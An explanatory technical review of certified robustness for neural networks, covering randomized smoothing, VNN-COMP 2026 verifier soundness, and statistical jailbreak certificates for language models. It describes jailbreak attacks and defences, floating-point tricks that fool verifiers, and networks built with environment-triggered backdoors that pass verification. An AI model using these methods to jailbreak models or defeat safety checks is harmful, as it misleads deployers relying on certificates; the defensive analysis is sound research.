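The last row gives the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples at this noise level, even for a network that always gives the same answer. Ten times as many samples would raise the radius only from 1.9 to about 2.2. Certifying much larger radii requires a larger σ.

At σ = 0.5, the noise added to such a photograph has a typical L2 length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the certified radius. The base classifier has to recognise photographs despite this noise, and ordinary training does not prepare it for that, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

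### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. For the toy network with σ = 0.25, about 97.5% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) get the correct class, which gives a radius of 0.49. This is close to 0.5, the distance from (0, 0) to the base classifier's nearest counterexample. But the two classifiers disagree at (0.49, 0.5). The base classifier picks the first class by a margin of 0.01. The smoothed classifier returns the second class because the boundary has a corner there, and only about 39% of the noisy copies get the first class.

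The guarantee applies in use only if the vote itself is deployed, which takes many runs per prediction. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Predicting a label without certifying a radius needs fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds, and the smoothed classifier was right on 65% of test images at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12%, because the vote was too close to decide with so few copies. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

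An attacker can also exploit abstentions. Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote may be almost evenly split. The correct class still has the majority in the smoothed classifier, but a program that estimates the vote from a sample may abstain. The certificate rules out a change to a wrong class but not an abstention.

The confidence level applies to each image separately. At an error probability of 0.001, a test on 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false radii on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, and show that correcting for possible false radii makes a negligible difference.

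### Results on ImageNet and the use of diffusion models

Increasing σ allows larger radii, but the noise hides more of the image and accuracy falls. In 2019, the best smoothed classifier at radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and labelled 67% of unmodified images correctly. For the best classifier at radius 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. An L2 radius of 1 allows, for example, changing each of a hundred pixel values by 25 brightness levels.

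One remedy is to remove the noise before classifying. The radius is valid for any base classifier, so the base classifier can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary image classifier. If the denoiser distorts an image, the vote becomes less clear and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee still holds.

Carlini and others proposed in 2022 to use a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they are trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. The method picks the step whose noise level matches σ, runs the model once to predict the noise, and subtracts it. Denoising over many steps would take longer and accumulate errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise,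 so at high noise levels the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Borrowing from PGD, they search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, then train the classifier further on the resulting images.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unmodified images in brackets:

| L2 radius | Classifier trained on noise (2019) | Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier (2022) | Denoiser, classifier trained further on denoised images (2022) | Denoiser, classifier trained on the hardest noise (2025) |
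|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 62% (73%) | 68% (76%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1 | 37% (57%) | 54% (73%) | 59% (76%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2 | 19% (57%) | 30% (59%) | 39% (67%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3 | 12% (44%) | 13% (59%) | 22% (67%) | 29% (68%) |

The improvement is not due to denoising alone, because the later systems also use stronger classifiers. The 2025 system combines a classifier of 87 million parameters with a denoiser of 552 million. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each of their percentages has a standard error of four to five points, and the one-point gain at radius 2 is not meaningful by itself. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius they can certify to about 3.2σ. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.6, so larger radii need σ = 1, which lowers accuracy on unmodified images from 79% to 68%.

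Later work tries to avoid this trade-off. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) let the denoising adapt to the image over many steps. They treat each step as a noisy measurement and use differential privacy to add up how much the steps can reveal about a change to the input. They report improvements in both certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the use of one σ for all images.

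### Why L∞ regions are hard for smoothing

The corners of a box of half-width h around an image with d values are at L2 distance h√d from the image, so the box fits inside the certified ball only if h is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)/√d. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The L2 radius of 0.5, at which certified accuracy is 74%, therefore corresponds to an L∞ radius of only a third of a brightness level.

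A better analysis of the same vote would not help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified region is exactly the L2 ball when only the vote shares are known. Every box whose corners extend outside this ball contains a point at which some base classifier with the same votes fails. Larger photographs could still help, because they tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. If doubling the height and width allows σ to double, h stays the same. Noise with a different distribution could also help, since it can certify regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes such attempts, along with a line of negative results about smoothing.

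On small images, the methods certify similar accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.8% on CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 0.5, which contains an L∞ box of radius 2.3/255. The best certified accuracy in the previous section was 66% at L∞ radius 2/255, using α,β-CROWN on a network trained to be verifiable. The networks and test samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Covering an L∞ radius of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74, but the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues stops at 1, where the best certified accuracy had fallen to 46.6%.

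### Conformal prediction in NNV and n2v

NNV and its Python successor, n2v, offer a statistical mode that leaves the network unchanged and estimates the set of outputs it produces on random inputs. This mode uses conformal prediction. Suppose we draw 99 random inputs from the region and compute a score for each. If we draw a hundredth input in the same way, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So there is a 95% probability that its score is no higher than the 95th smallest of the 99.

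That 95% is an average over all the samples we might have drawn, and the limit from our particular 99 inputs may cover less. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) therefore states two numbers. Coverage is the probability that a new random input stays within the limit, and confidence is the probability of drawing a sample for which that coverage holds. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) sets both to 99.9%, which takes at least 9,230 samples when the second-largest score is the limit.

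For a network with many outputs, a box around the sampled outputs would be too loose, so NNV trains a small surrogate network to imitate the large one. NNV then computes a sound output set for the surrogate over the whole region. The scores measure how far the two networks' outputs differ. NNV enlarges the surrogate's set by the limit on that difference and checks whether the enlarged set contains any unsafe outputs.

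Tumlin and colleagues tested this on TinyYOLO, an object detector. They picked three of its 72 VNN-COMP 2023 instances at random, with an L∞ radius of 1/255, and the tool returned "unsat" for each in 111 to 132 seconds. They caution that the set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so "unsat" holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. In the VNN-COMP 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers also describe the guarantees as only probabilistic.

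For a single yes-or-no property, plain sampling gives a slightly stronger result. If none of 9,230 random inputs violates the property, the violating share is below 0.075% at 99.9% confidence. The conformal method is more useful for obtaining the output set itself, for example to check it against other specifications or pass it to a further stage of sound analysis. It also suits segmentation networks, which label every pixel, because one conformal set covers the outputs for all pixels together. If each pixel instead had its own certificate with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong could reach 100% with a thousand pixels.

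The choice of surrogate matters for inputs that random sampling misses. On the linear classifier from the start of this section, a box around sampled margins would stay near 0.5, so the tool would return "unsat" despite the counterexample. A surrogate that closely approximates this classifier has a sound output set that reaches down to −0.5, so the tool would not return "unsat". But surrogates are hard to train when many input values can change, so Hashemi and colleagues replace the trained surrogate with the convex hull of sampled outputs. This handles larger regions, but on the linear classifier the hull would again contain only margins near 0.5.

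### Certificates for language models

The deterministic methods for language models in the previous section cover tiny changes to the embeddings. Statistical methods can handle much larger models and allow changes to the text. Their guarantees depend on which part of the process they treat as random.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate limits on the probability that a language model will give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The model chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. The researchers sample answers, label each one with a classifier or a human moderator, and calculate the limits from these labels. If 10,000 answers are all harmless, the probability of a harmful one is below 0.053% at 99% confidence,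 which still allows a rate of up to 530 harmful answers per million requests.

When no sampled answer is harmful, sampling gives a useless lower limit of zero on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues saw this in one test at a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random the choices are, although four harmful answers appeared at a higher one. They therefore search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. If a partial answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the model starts its answer this way with probability 0.001. If the partial answer is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the total probability of harm is at least 0.001. They steer the search with a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless answers. A poor direction lowers the limit but doesn't make it invalid. The limit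 can prove that harm has at least a certain probability, but not that the model is safe. Neither this limit nor one from sampling covers a reworded prompt.

*Lumos* (2025) treats the jailbreak as random. For each of ten prompts, it draws 50 random jailbreaks and bounds the probability of a safe answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the lower bound was above 54% on seven prompts. On the other three, the upper bound was 21%, so the certificates show that the model usually fails on them. Some bounds are too wide to support a comparison. For Llama-3.2-3B on the first prompt, they were 60% to 100% with jailbreaks and 21% to 100% without them, which leaves unclear which case is safer. The bounds apply to randomly drawn jailbreaks, but an attacker can choose the most effective one.

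SmoothLLM applies smoothing to text by randomly changing some characters in each of several copies of the prompt and combining the model's answers. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. The success rates of two common attacks fell gradually as more characters changed, so the new certificate assumes only that an attack fails at that point with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This certificate still depends on how the tested attacks behaved, and it no longer applies if an attacker breaks the assumption by designing a prompt to survive random changes.

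Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a guarantee against every attack that changes a limited number of tokens. Their method hides all but k randomly chosen tokens of the user's text, keeps the system prompt and template visible, and asks the model whether to refuse. It repeats this many times and takes the majority. If an attacker changes R of the N user tokens, a random view contains none of the changed ones with probability

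**P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)**

where C counts the ways to choose k tokens. The answers on those views stay the same. Cheng and colleagues call the certificate deterministic, although they estimate the votes by sampling.

The method certifies R changes if the majority answer's lead over the other answer is greater than 1 − 2P, where P is the probability that a view shows none of the changed tokens. This condition is too weak. Suppose the text has three tokens, each view shows one, and the model refuses on all three views. For R = 2, P is 1/3 and the lead is 1, which is greater than 1 − 2/3, so the method certifies two changes. But an attacker who changes two tokens controls two of the three views and can change the majority answer. The lead must be greater than 2(1 − P), because each view the attacker flips moves a vote from the majority to the other answer and so reduces the lead by two votes.

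Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence, which includes training the model on partly hidden prompts, lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The error does not affect this figure, which covers only the attacks they ran. Under the valid condition, the guarantee for a text of 100 tokens with 10 visible in each view covers at most six changed tokens, even when every vote is a refusal. The count assumes that the other tokens keep their positions. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later token, so nearly every position counts as changed.

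## How to check the verdict

When a tool reports "falsified", it also returns an input that anyone with the network can run to see the wrong output. A "verified" result is harder to check because the tool usually returns only the word "unsat", with no record of the long computation behind it, which often ran on a graphics processor. If a bug made one of the bounds too high, the result would look the same.

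### Running a counterexample

At ε = 0.6 the toy network has the counterexample (0.6, 0), with a margin of −0.2. To check it, we confirm that the input lies in the square, run the network and compare the scores. Rounding can make this check fail. Most networks take their inputs in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits. The closest single-precision number to 0.6 is about 0.600000024, which lies outside the square. The next number down, about 0.599999964, lies inside and still gives a counterexample. An attack that skips this adjustment can return an invalid counterexample even when the claim is false.

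Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the limits in the specification by up to a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the question being checked. Suppose the toy network's radius is 0.49996 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The lowest margin is 0.00008, so the claim is true and a sound verifier can prove it. But the input (0.50001, 0) is only 0.00005 outside the square and has a margin of −0.00002, so the tolerance rule would accept it as a counterexample. So one tool could earn points for proving the claim and another for refuting it.

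In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. They also ignored the outputs that a tool reported and computed them again in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks, on a CPU. If the input was in the region and the recomputed output broke the condition exactly, the counterexample was correct, and every tool that had answered "unsat" had made an error. If the output met the condition for a counterexample only within 0.0001, the tool avoided a penalty, but its counterexample did not count against other tools. In the example above, the input (0.49996, 0) falls into this class. (Ladner and colleagues write that such answers received full points, but also that only exact counterexamples received the regular score.)

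The organisers kept a tolerance on the output because two programs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. They acknowledge that fixing the program's version makes the check reproducible but still dependent on the program, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one program and not in another.

### What the penalties catch

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. This deters guessing on most benchmarks, but no tool found a counterexample on four of the 24 in the regular track, so a program that always printed "unsat" would have received full marks on those four.

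The organisers usually don't know the right answers. They can charge a tool with an error only if its own counterexample fails the check, or if it answered "unsat" and another tool's counterexample passes. Ladner and colleagues count both kinds of error together with missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Wrong or missing counterexample | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
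| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware 2, ACAS Xu 1, a control benchmark 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, among them Vibecheck and PyRAT, have no errors listed.

Agate has the largest number of errors, but they are the least worrying. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples before it wrote them out. One of its errors is on a benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, so Agate must have claimed a violation on that instance. A broken counterexample loses the tool points, but anyone who runs it through the network can see that it doesn't violate the property.

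For some of the other tools, we can work out part of the answer from the totals. On ACAS Xu, 139 properties hold and 47 do not. ACT proved 132 and falsified 46, which leaves only one false property for its three errors. At least two of the errors are therefore on true properties, where ACT must have submitted counterexamples that failed the check. On the distribution-shift benchmark, ACT proved all 64 true properties, so its seven errors are all on false ones. The totals do not show whether it submitted invalid counterexamples for these or claimed to have proved them.

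NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP are similar. It proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at most 28 of the errors are on true properties, and at least 58 are on boxes that do contain a counterexample. NeuralSAT's entry lists the same version of the code as its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and that version was written before the organisers tightened the check. Some of the 86 may therefore be counterexamples that the old tolerance would have accepted. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks because of the penalties. Without the penalties, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

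### Two hundred proofs that nobody could refute

The results on the vision transformers show the weakness of this system. ACT answered "unsat" on all 200 instances, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so the organisers had no grounds to question ACT's answers and gave it full marks.

There are reasons to doubt ACT's result on the transformer benchmark. ACT proved far fewer properties than the leading tools on other hard benchmarks. It proved 35 on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and one of a possible 50 on SAT ReLU. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for the whole transformer benchmark, but according to *SoundnessBench*, that result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

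All 200 properties may still be true, since the developers had removed the images on which PGD succeeded. If so, ACT's answers are all correct, but that would not make them proofs, because an unsound procedure can be right on every instance of a benchmark and still be wrong on another network.

Doubt about ACT's answers also affects the other tools' scores, because each tool's benchmark score is a percentage of the best result. ACT's result of 200 reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the transformers from 100 to 61.5. However, removing ACT's answers on this benchmark would not change the overall ranking.

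### Planting counterexamples

If a benchmark's developers know the right answers, they can catch a false proof even when no tool finds a counterexample. SAT ReLU, with its formulas of known solvability, works this way. *SoundnessBench* applies the idea to networks of the usual types. Its developers train networks that have a counterexample in a place they chose, and make it so hard to find that a verifier must go through its actual proof procedure. The procedure has four steps:

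1. Draw a random input of 10 to 75 values and give it one of two labels at random.
2. Choose the counterexample by moving every value up or down by at least 98% of the radius, so that it lies close to a corner of the region.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point and the right label at every point that PGD finds.
4. Attack the finished network with PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, and then with AutoAttack. Discard every counterexample planted in a region where either attack succeeds.

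The two aims in step 3 conflict, and the developers needed two techniques to reconcile them. They stop increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. They also train on the last 300 attack points for each input rather than only the newest, since a network trained to resist a new point tends to lose its resistance to earlier ones.

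Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 survived step 4. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 from the counterexample. If the pocket of errors were a cube of that half-width, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of a 25-dimensional input region. The benchmark contains an equal number of regions without planted counterexamples, so that a developer cannot assume every "unsat" is wrong.

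The developers tested 2023 and 2024 versions of four verifiers and found false proofs in three. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for regions with planted counterexamples on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. In both tools, the version that splits on neurons reported proofs for all nine such regions of one network. The error was in auto_LiRPA, which both tools used to compute bounds. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width between one average and the next. On five values in a row, a window of three that moves one place at a time gives three averages, but one that moves three places gives only one. When a network's window moved by a different amount than its width, the library computed bounds for the wrong layer and gave no warning. Its maintainers fixed the bug after receiving the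 test cases.

This case also shows that agreement between tools, a common source of reassurance, can be misleading. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on those nine regions because they shared the faulty code. Agreement is better evidence when the tools were written separately. PyRAT, which was written separately from these two, made no false claim in this test.

The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported 19 of the 20 planted regions on two small transformers as verified, along with all ten on a network with another smooth nonlinearity. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no such errors in the test, but the test could not include transformers, which that version no longer supports.

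In 2026 the competition used two new networks and 60 instances built on the same principle. Five tools each proved 14 properties and no tool proved more, which suggests that 14 are true and 46 are false. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. No other tool found any. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and knew how such counterexamples are hidden, which may have helped it find so many, but all 45 passed the organisers' check, so they are genuine.

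If 46 properties are false, both tools proved the 14 true ones, so α,β-CROWN's one error and NeuralSAT's eight on this benchmark were all on false properties. The totals again don't show whether these errors were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier that times out on every hard instance also passes. CORA proved 14 properties, found no counterexamples and received no penalty. The test also covers only the layers in its networks.

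A check that takes less compute is to run sampled inputs through the network and compare every intermediate value with the bounds the verifier computed for it, as ACT's developers do. On the toy network at ε = 0.4, z₁ can reach 0.8. If a bug set its upper bound to 0.7, running the input (0.4, 0.4) would expose the error. But random inputs rarely reach such extremes, so the check may miss a bound that is only slightly wrong.

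### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves its claim about a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network in use rounds after every operation. In single precision, the numbers just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 are two apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In double precision, the result is 1.

A network with one input x between 0.9 and 1 can turn this into a false guarantee:

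z₁ = x + 16,777,216
z₂ = ReLU(z₁) − 16,777,216
margin = ReLU(z₂) − 0.5

In exact arithmetic z₂ equals x, so the margin is at least 0.4 and the claim is true. In single precision z₁ rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in the range, so z₂ is 0 and the margin is −0.5. A verifier that models the network in real arithmetic correctly returns "verified" for that model, but every input in the region is a counterexample when the network runs in single precision.

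Ordinary training does not produce weights like these, and rounding normally changes a score only around its sixth or seventh digit. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that errors this small are enough to break the claims of a complete verifier. They used MIPVerify, which applies the mixed-integer method described earlier, on networks trained to resist PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker may choose the image but not change the network:

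1. Dim a photograph little by little until MIPVerify only just proves it robust. If the brightness falls by one more ten-millionth, the proof fails.
2. Use the verifier itself to find the input in the region where the margin is lowest, which is now barely above zero.
3. Change small patches of that input at random by up to 0.0000002 per value, keep the changes that lower the computed margin, and stay inside the region.

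Step 3 works because rounding makes the scores jump irregularly when the input changes by a millionth or less, even though no ReLU switches between on and off. It produces an image that the running network mislabels, inside a region that had been verified as safe with MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard checked in both single and double precision that the image lies inside the region, which rules out the boundary effects described above. They attacked five CPU and GPU implementations of convolution separately, because each rounds differently and has its own adversarial images.

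These image pairs are artificial, because the attacker has to tune the first image until the true margin is almost zero, and a typical verified image has a larger margin. Requiring a lower bound of, say, 0.001 instead of zero should stop this attack on an ordinary network whose rounding errors are much smaller. Jia and Rinard reject such fixes because, in their second scenario, the attacker also supplies the network and can design weights that make CROWN return a wrong result. In the three-line network above, the gap between the exact and the computed margin is at least 0.9, and multiplying the last layer by 1,000 makes it at least 900, so no fixed safety margin covers every network that an attacker might submit.

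To account for rounding error, a verifier usually rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. PyRAT does this, but its team claims floating-point soundness for the 2026 entry only on the CPU, and chose a machine with a GPU for the competition.

### The network as it runs

Rounding outwards keeps the proof valid for exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that exact arithmetic is the wrong target, because the same network gives different results on different machines. Parallel hardware can add a long list of numbers in any order, and the order may change from one run to the next. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the machine adds from left to right and 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first.

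Interval arithmetic alone does not solve this. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets the interval from 1 to 1, which is exact for the real-valued sum but excludes the 0 that the deployed network computes. A verifier that adds from left to right and rounds outwards gets the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results. The paper proves that interval bounds cover the floating-point value if the verifier adds in an order that produces the lowest or the highest result, but that order is usually unknown.

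In theory, such a sum is a constant that looks like a harmless bias, but on a real machine its value depends on the precision or the order of operations. An attacker can therefore use it to detect the setting in which the network is running. The researchers built networks that use this signal to switch on a backdoor. These networks behave normally in the theoretical model and in most settings, but can swap their classes in the setting the attacker targets. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly. Exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the proof about the theoretical network was already correct.

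The threat is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it requires someone to design the weights maliciously and know where the network will run. This is a realistic concern for a company that accepts an outside network because it has a certificate, but much less so for a team checking a network it trained itself. That team still faces ordinary rounding error, which matters only when a proved margin is very small.

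VNN-COMP 2026 has the same mismatch. The organisers check a "sat" answer by running the network in one version of ONNX Runtime, while most "unsat" answers concern the network in exact arithmetic. Near the boundary, both answers can be correct for the same problem. Deploying a network that uses integer or fixed-point arithmetic can avoid this, because its rounding is easier to bound. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for this reason.

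### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could also return its proof in a form that another program can check. For the toy network at ε = 0.4, the branch-and-bound proof had three cases. In each one, a counterexample would have to satisfy a few linear inequalities, and adding them up gives a contradiction. Here r₂ is the output of the second neuron, and "2 ×" means that the checker adds the inequality twice:

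| Case | Inequalities that a counterexample would satisfy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 ≤ 2x₁, and 2 × (x₁ ≤ 0.4) | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂, x₁ ≤ 0.4, x₂ ≤ 0.4 | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1 ≤ r₂, r₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.4, ½ × (x₁ ≤ 0.4), ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 0.4) | 1 ≤ 0.8 |

The proof file needs only the list of cases and the multipliers. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region, that each inequality follows from the network, the region or the split, and that the sums are right. The inequality for r₂ in the last row is the upper line of the triangle, which depends on the limits −0.8 and 0.8, so the checker also has to confirm those limits. It does no searching, and its result holds even if the solver, the splitting rule or the graphics code that found the proof has bugs. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities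 has no solution.

A checker like this can be short enough for a person to read in full. If it reads the network file with its own code, it also catches errors like the one in auto_LiRPA, because the inequalities in the proof would not follow from the real pooling layer. If it reuses the verifier's code for reading networks, it repeats the error.

Part of the overhead is storing the multipliers for every case the verifier closes. With 10,000 unstable neurons, 100,000 cases and one single-precision multiplier per neuron and case, that is a billion numbers, or four gigabytes for one property. The checker must then go through each case again, although it skips the tuning and the dead ends. Exact arithmetic adds to the time, because multiplying by weights with 24 binary digits makes the exact products about 24 digits longer at each layer. A checker can avoid this by rounding outwards. Transformers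 are harder to check because softmax contains exponentials that no fraction represents exactly, so the checker needs its own sound bounds for them.

VNN-COMP cannot yet measure how much this overhead matters in practice, because it does not require tools to return proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal and point to growing research, including work by the teams behind NeuralSAT and Reluplex. *SoundnessBench* notes that each existing system produces proofs only for a particular verifier and so cannot test the others. A common proof format that every tool could write would remove this limitation. It would also have settled the question of ACT's 200 answers, which the competition had to leave open.

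A checked proof still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic and to the specification as written. Checking the proof rules out a mistake in the verifier, but does not address differences between the network in the proof and the network that runs.

### A verifier written by a language model

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, makes the question of trust more pressing. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people develop by telling a language model what they want and judging the results, often without reading much of the code. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques in the previous sections: bound propagation with tuned slopes, zonotopes, exact geometric analysis, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver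 that runs on the graphics processor. Wehbe and Bak describe this solver as "maybe new".

It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track and scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 3,164 instances and 2,344.0 points for α,β-CROWN. It has no listed errors, whereas nnenum, an older tool that Wehbe and Bak also work on, has 58.

The organisers ran the 1,161 counterexamples that Vibecheck found, so accepting them doesn't require trusting the tool. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is indirect but fairly good. At least 1,182 instances have a valid counterexample, and Vibecheck did not claim a proof ("unsat") on any of them, including the 46 or so on SoundnessBench, where false proofs are most likely to show. It also did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark in the regular track, so it has no unexplained lead like ACT's on the transformers.

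The benchmarks and earlier results are public, though, so developers can compare their tool's answers with those of other tools and fix any disagreements. A tool developed this way is well tested on the kinds of network in the competition but may be untested on others. Hand-written tools have the same problem. The pooling error was still in the version of α,β-CROWN that competed in 2024, and it was found only when somebody built a network that the library's developers had not anticipated. With a tool like Vibecheck, there may also be nobody who knows the code well enough to say which networks it may mishandle. A certificate with each "unsat" would make that matter much less, because a user would need to trust only the checker.

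## What a set of certificates says about a system in use

A proof covers one network and one specification. People who put a classifier into a car or a clinic want to know how it will behave on new inputs, some of which may come from an attacker. Using certificates to predict that behavior requires assumptions about where future inputs come from and how an attacker can change them, and also a model of the machine if the network controls one.

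### From test images to future images

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the CNN-7 network from the section on costs had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an L∞ radius of 2/255. Its certificates cover 6,604 small boxes in the space of all images, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. The test results therefore apply to new images only as a percentage. If test images and future images are random draws from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the certified percentage is likely to differ between them. With 10,000 test images, we can be 99% confident that α,β-CROWN would certify at least 64.5% of future images. With 100 test images, the margin of error would be 15 percentage points instead of 1.5.

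Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, use this share as a lower limit on accuracy under attack. They assume that images of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label stays the same within ε of every image. Under these assumptions, even if an attacker changes each future image by up to ε, the network's accuracy cannot fall below the share of images that it classifies correctly with a certificate. For CNN-7, nearly two in three attacked images would still get the right label, but the figure does not identify which ones. The limit no longer applies if future images come from a different source, such as a new camera.

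The certified percentage also applies only to one particular set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test digits, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they show frost, the standard deviation in the certified percentage reached 11.8 points.

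Choosing the seed with the best result may not help. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was strong on MNIST and weak on the Mars images. With only ten networks and 50 images per half, chance may explain part of the weak correlation. The spread between seeds matters more in practice, because it means a company that retrains its network, even to the same accuracy, has to run the verifier again.

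### A certificate for each incoming input

A system can also run a certifier on every input it receives and decline to answer when the certifier fails. An attacker might change an image x by at most ε, so that the network receives x′ instead. If the certifier proves that the label is constant within ε of x′, then x has the same label as x′, and the attack has not changed the network's answer. Mangal and colleagues prove this and note that the certifier has to be very fast, which in their view rules out linear relaxation and randomized smoothing.

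Lipschitz-bounded networks need only one pass. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, the quantity that Szegedy and colleagues bounded for AlexNet. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review a decade of work on networks whose constant is small by construction, usually because no layer can stretch a distance at all. For the L2 distance, the certified radius is

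**margin / (√2 · L)**

The √2 appears because moving the list of scores by a distance s can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2·s. With L = 1, the cat photograph from the first section, whose margin was 1.1, gets a radius of 0.78. With AlexNet's bound of 790,000, the same margin would give a radius of about one millionth. Brau and colleagues therefore stress that training must also increase the margins. The method also limits the choice of network, because the standard attention step in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant.

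Attackers can also exploit a system that declines to answer when a check fails. According to Mangal and colleagues, they can make the system less useful, for example by slightly changing harmless images so that the certifier fails on them.

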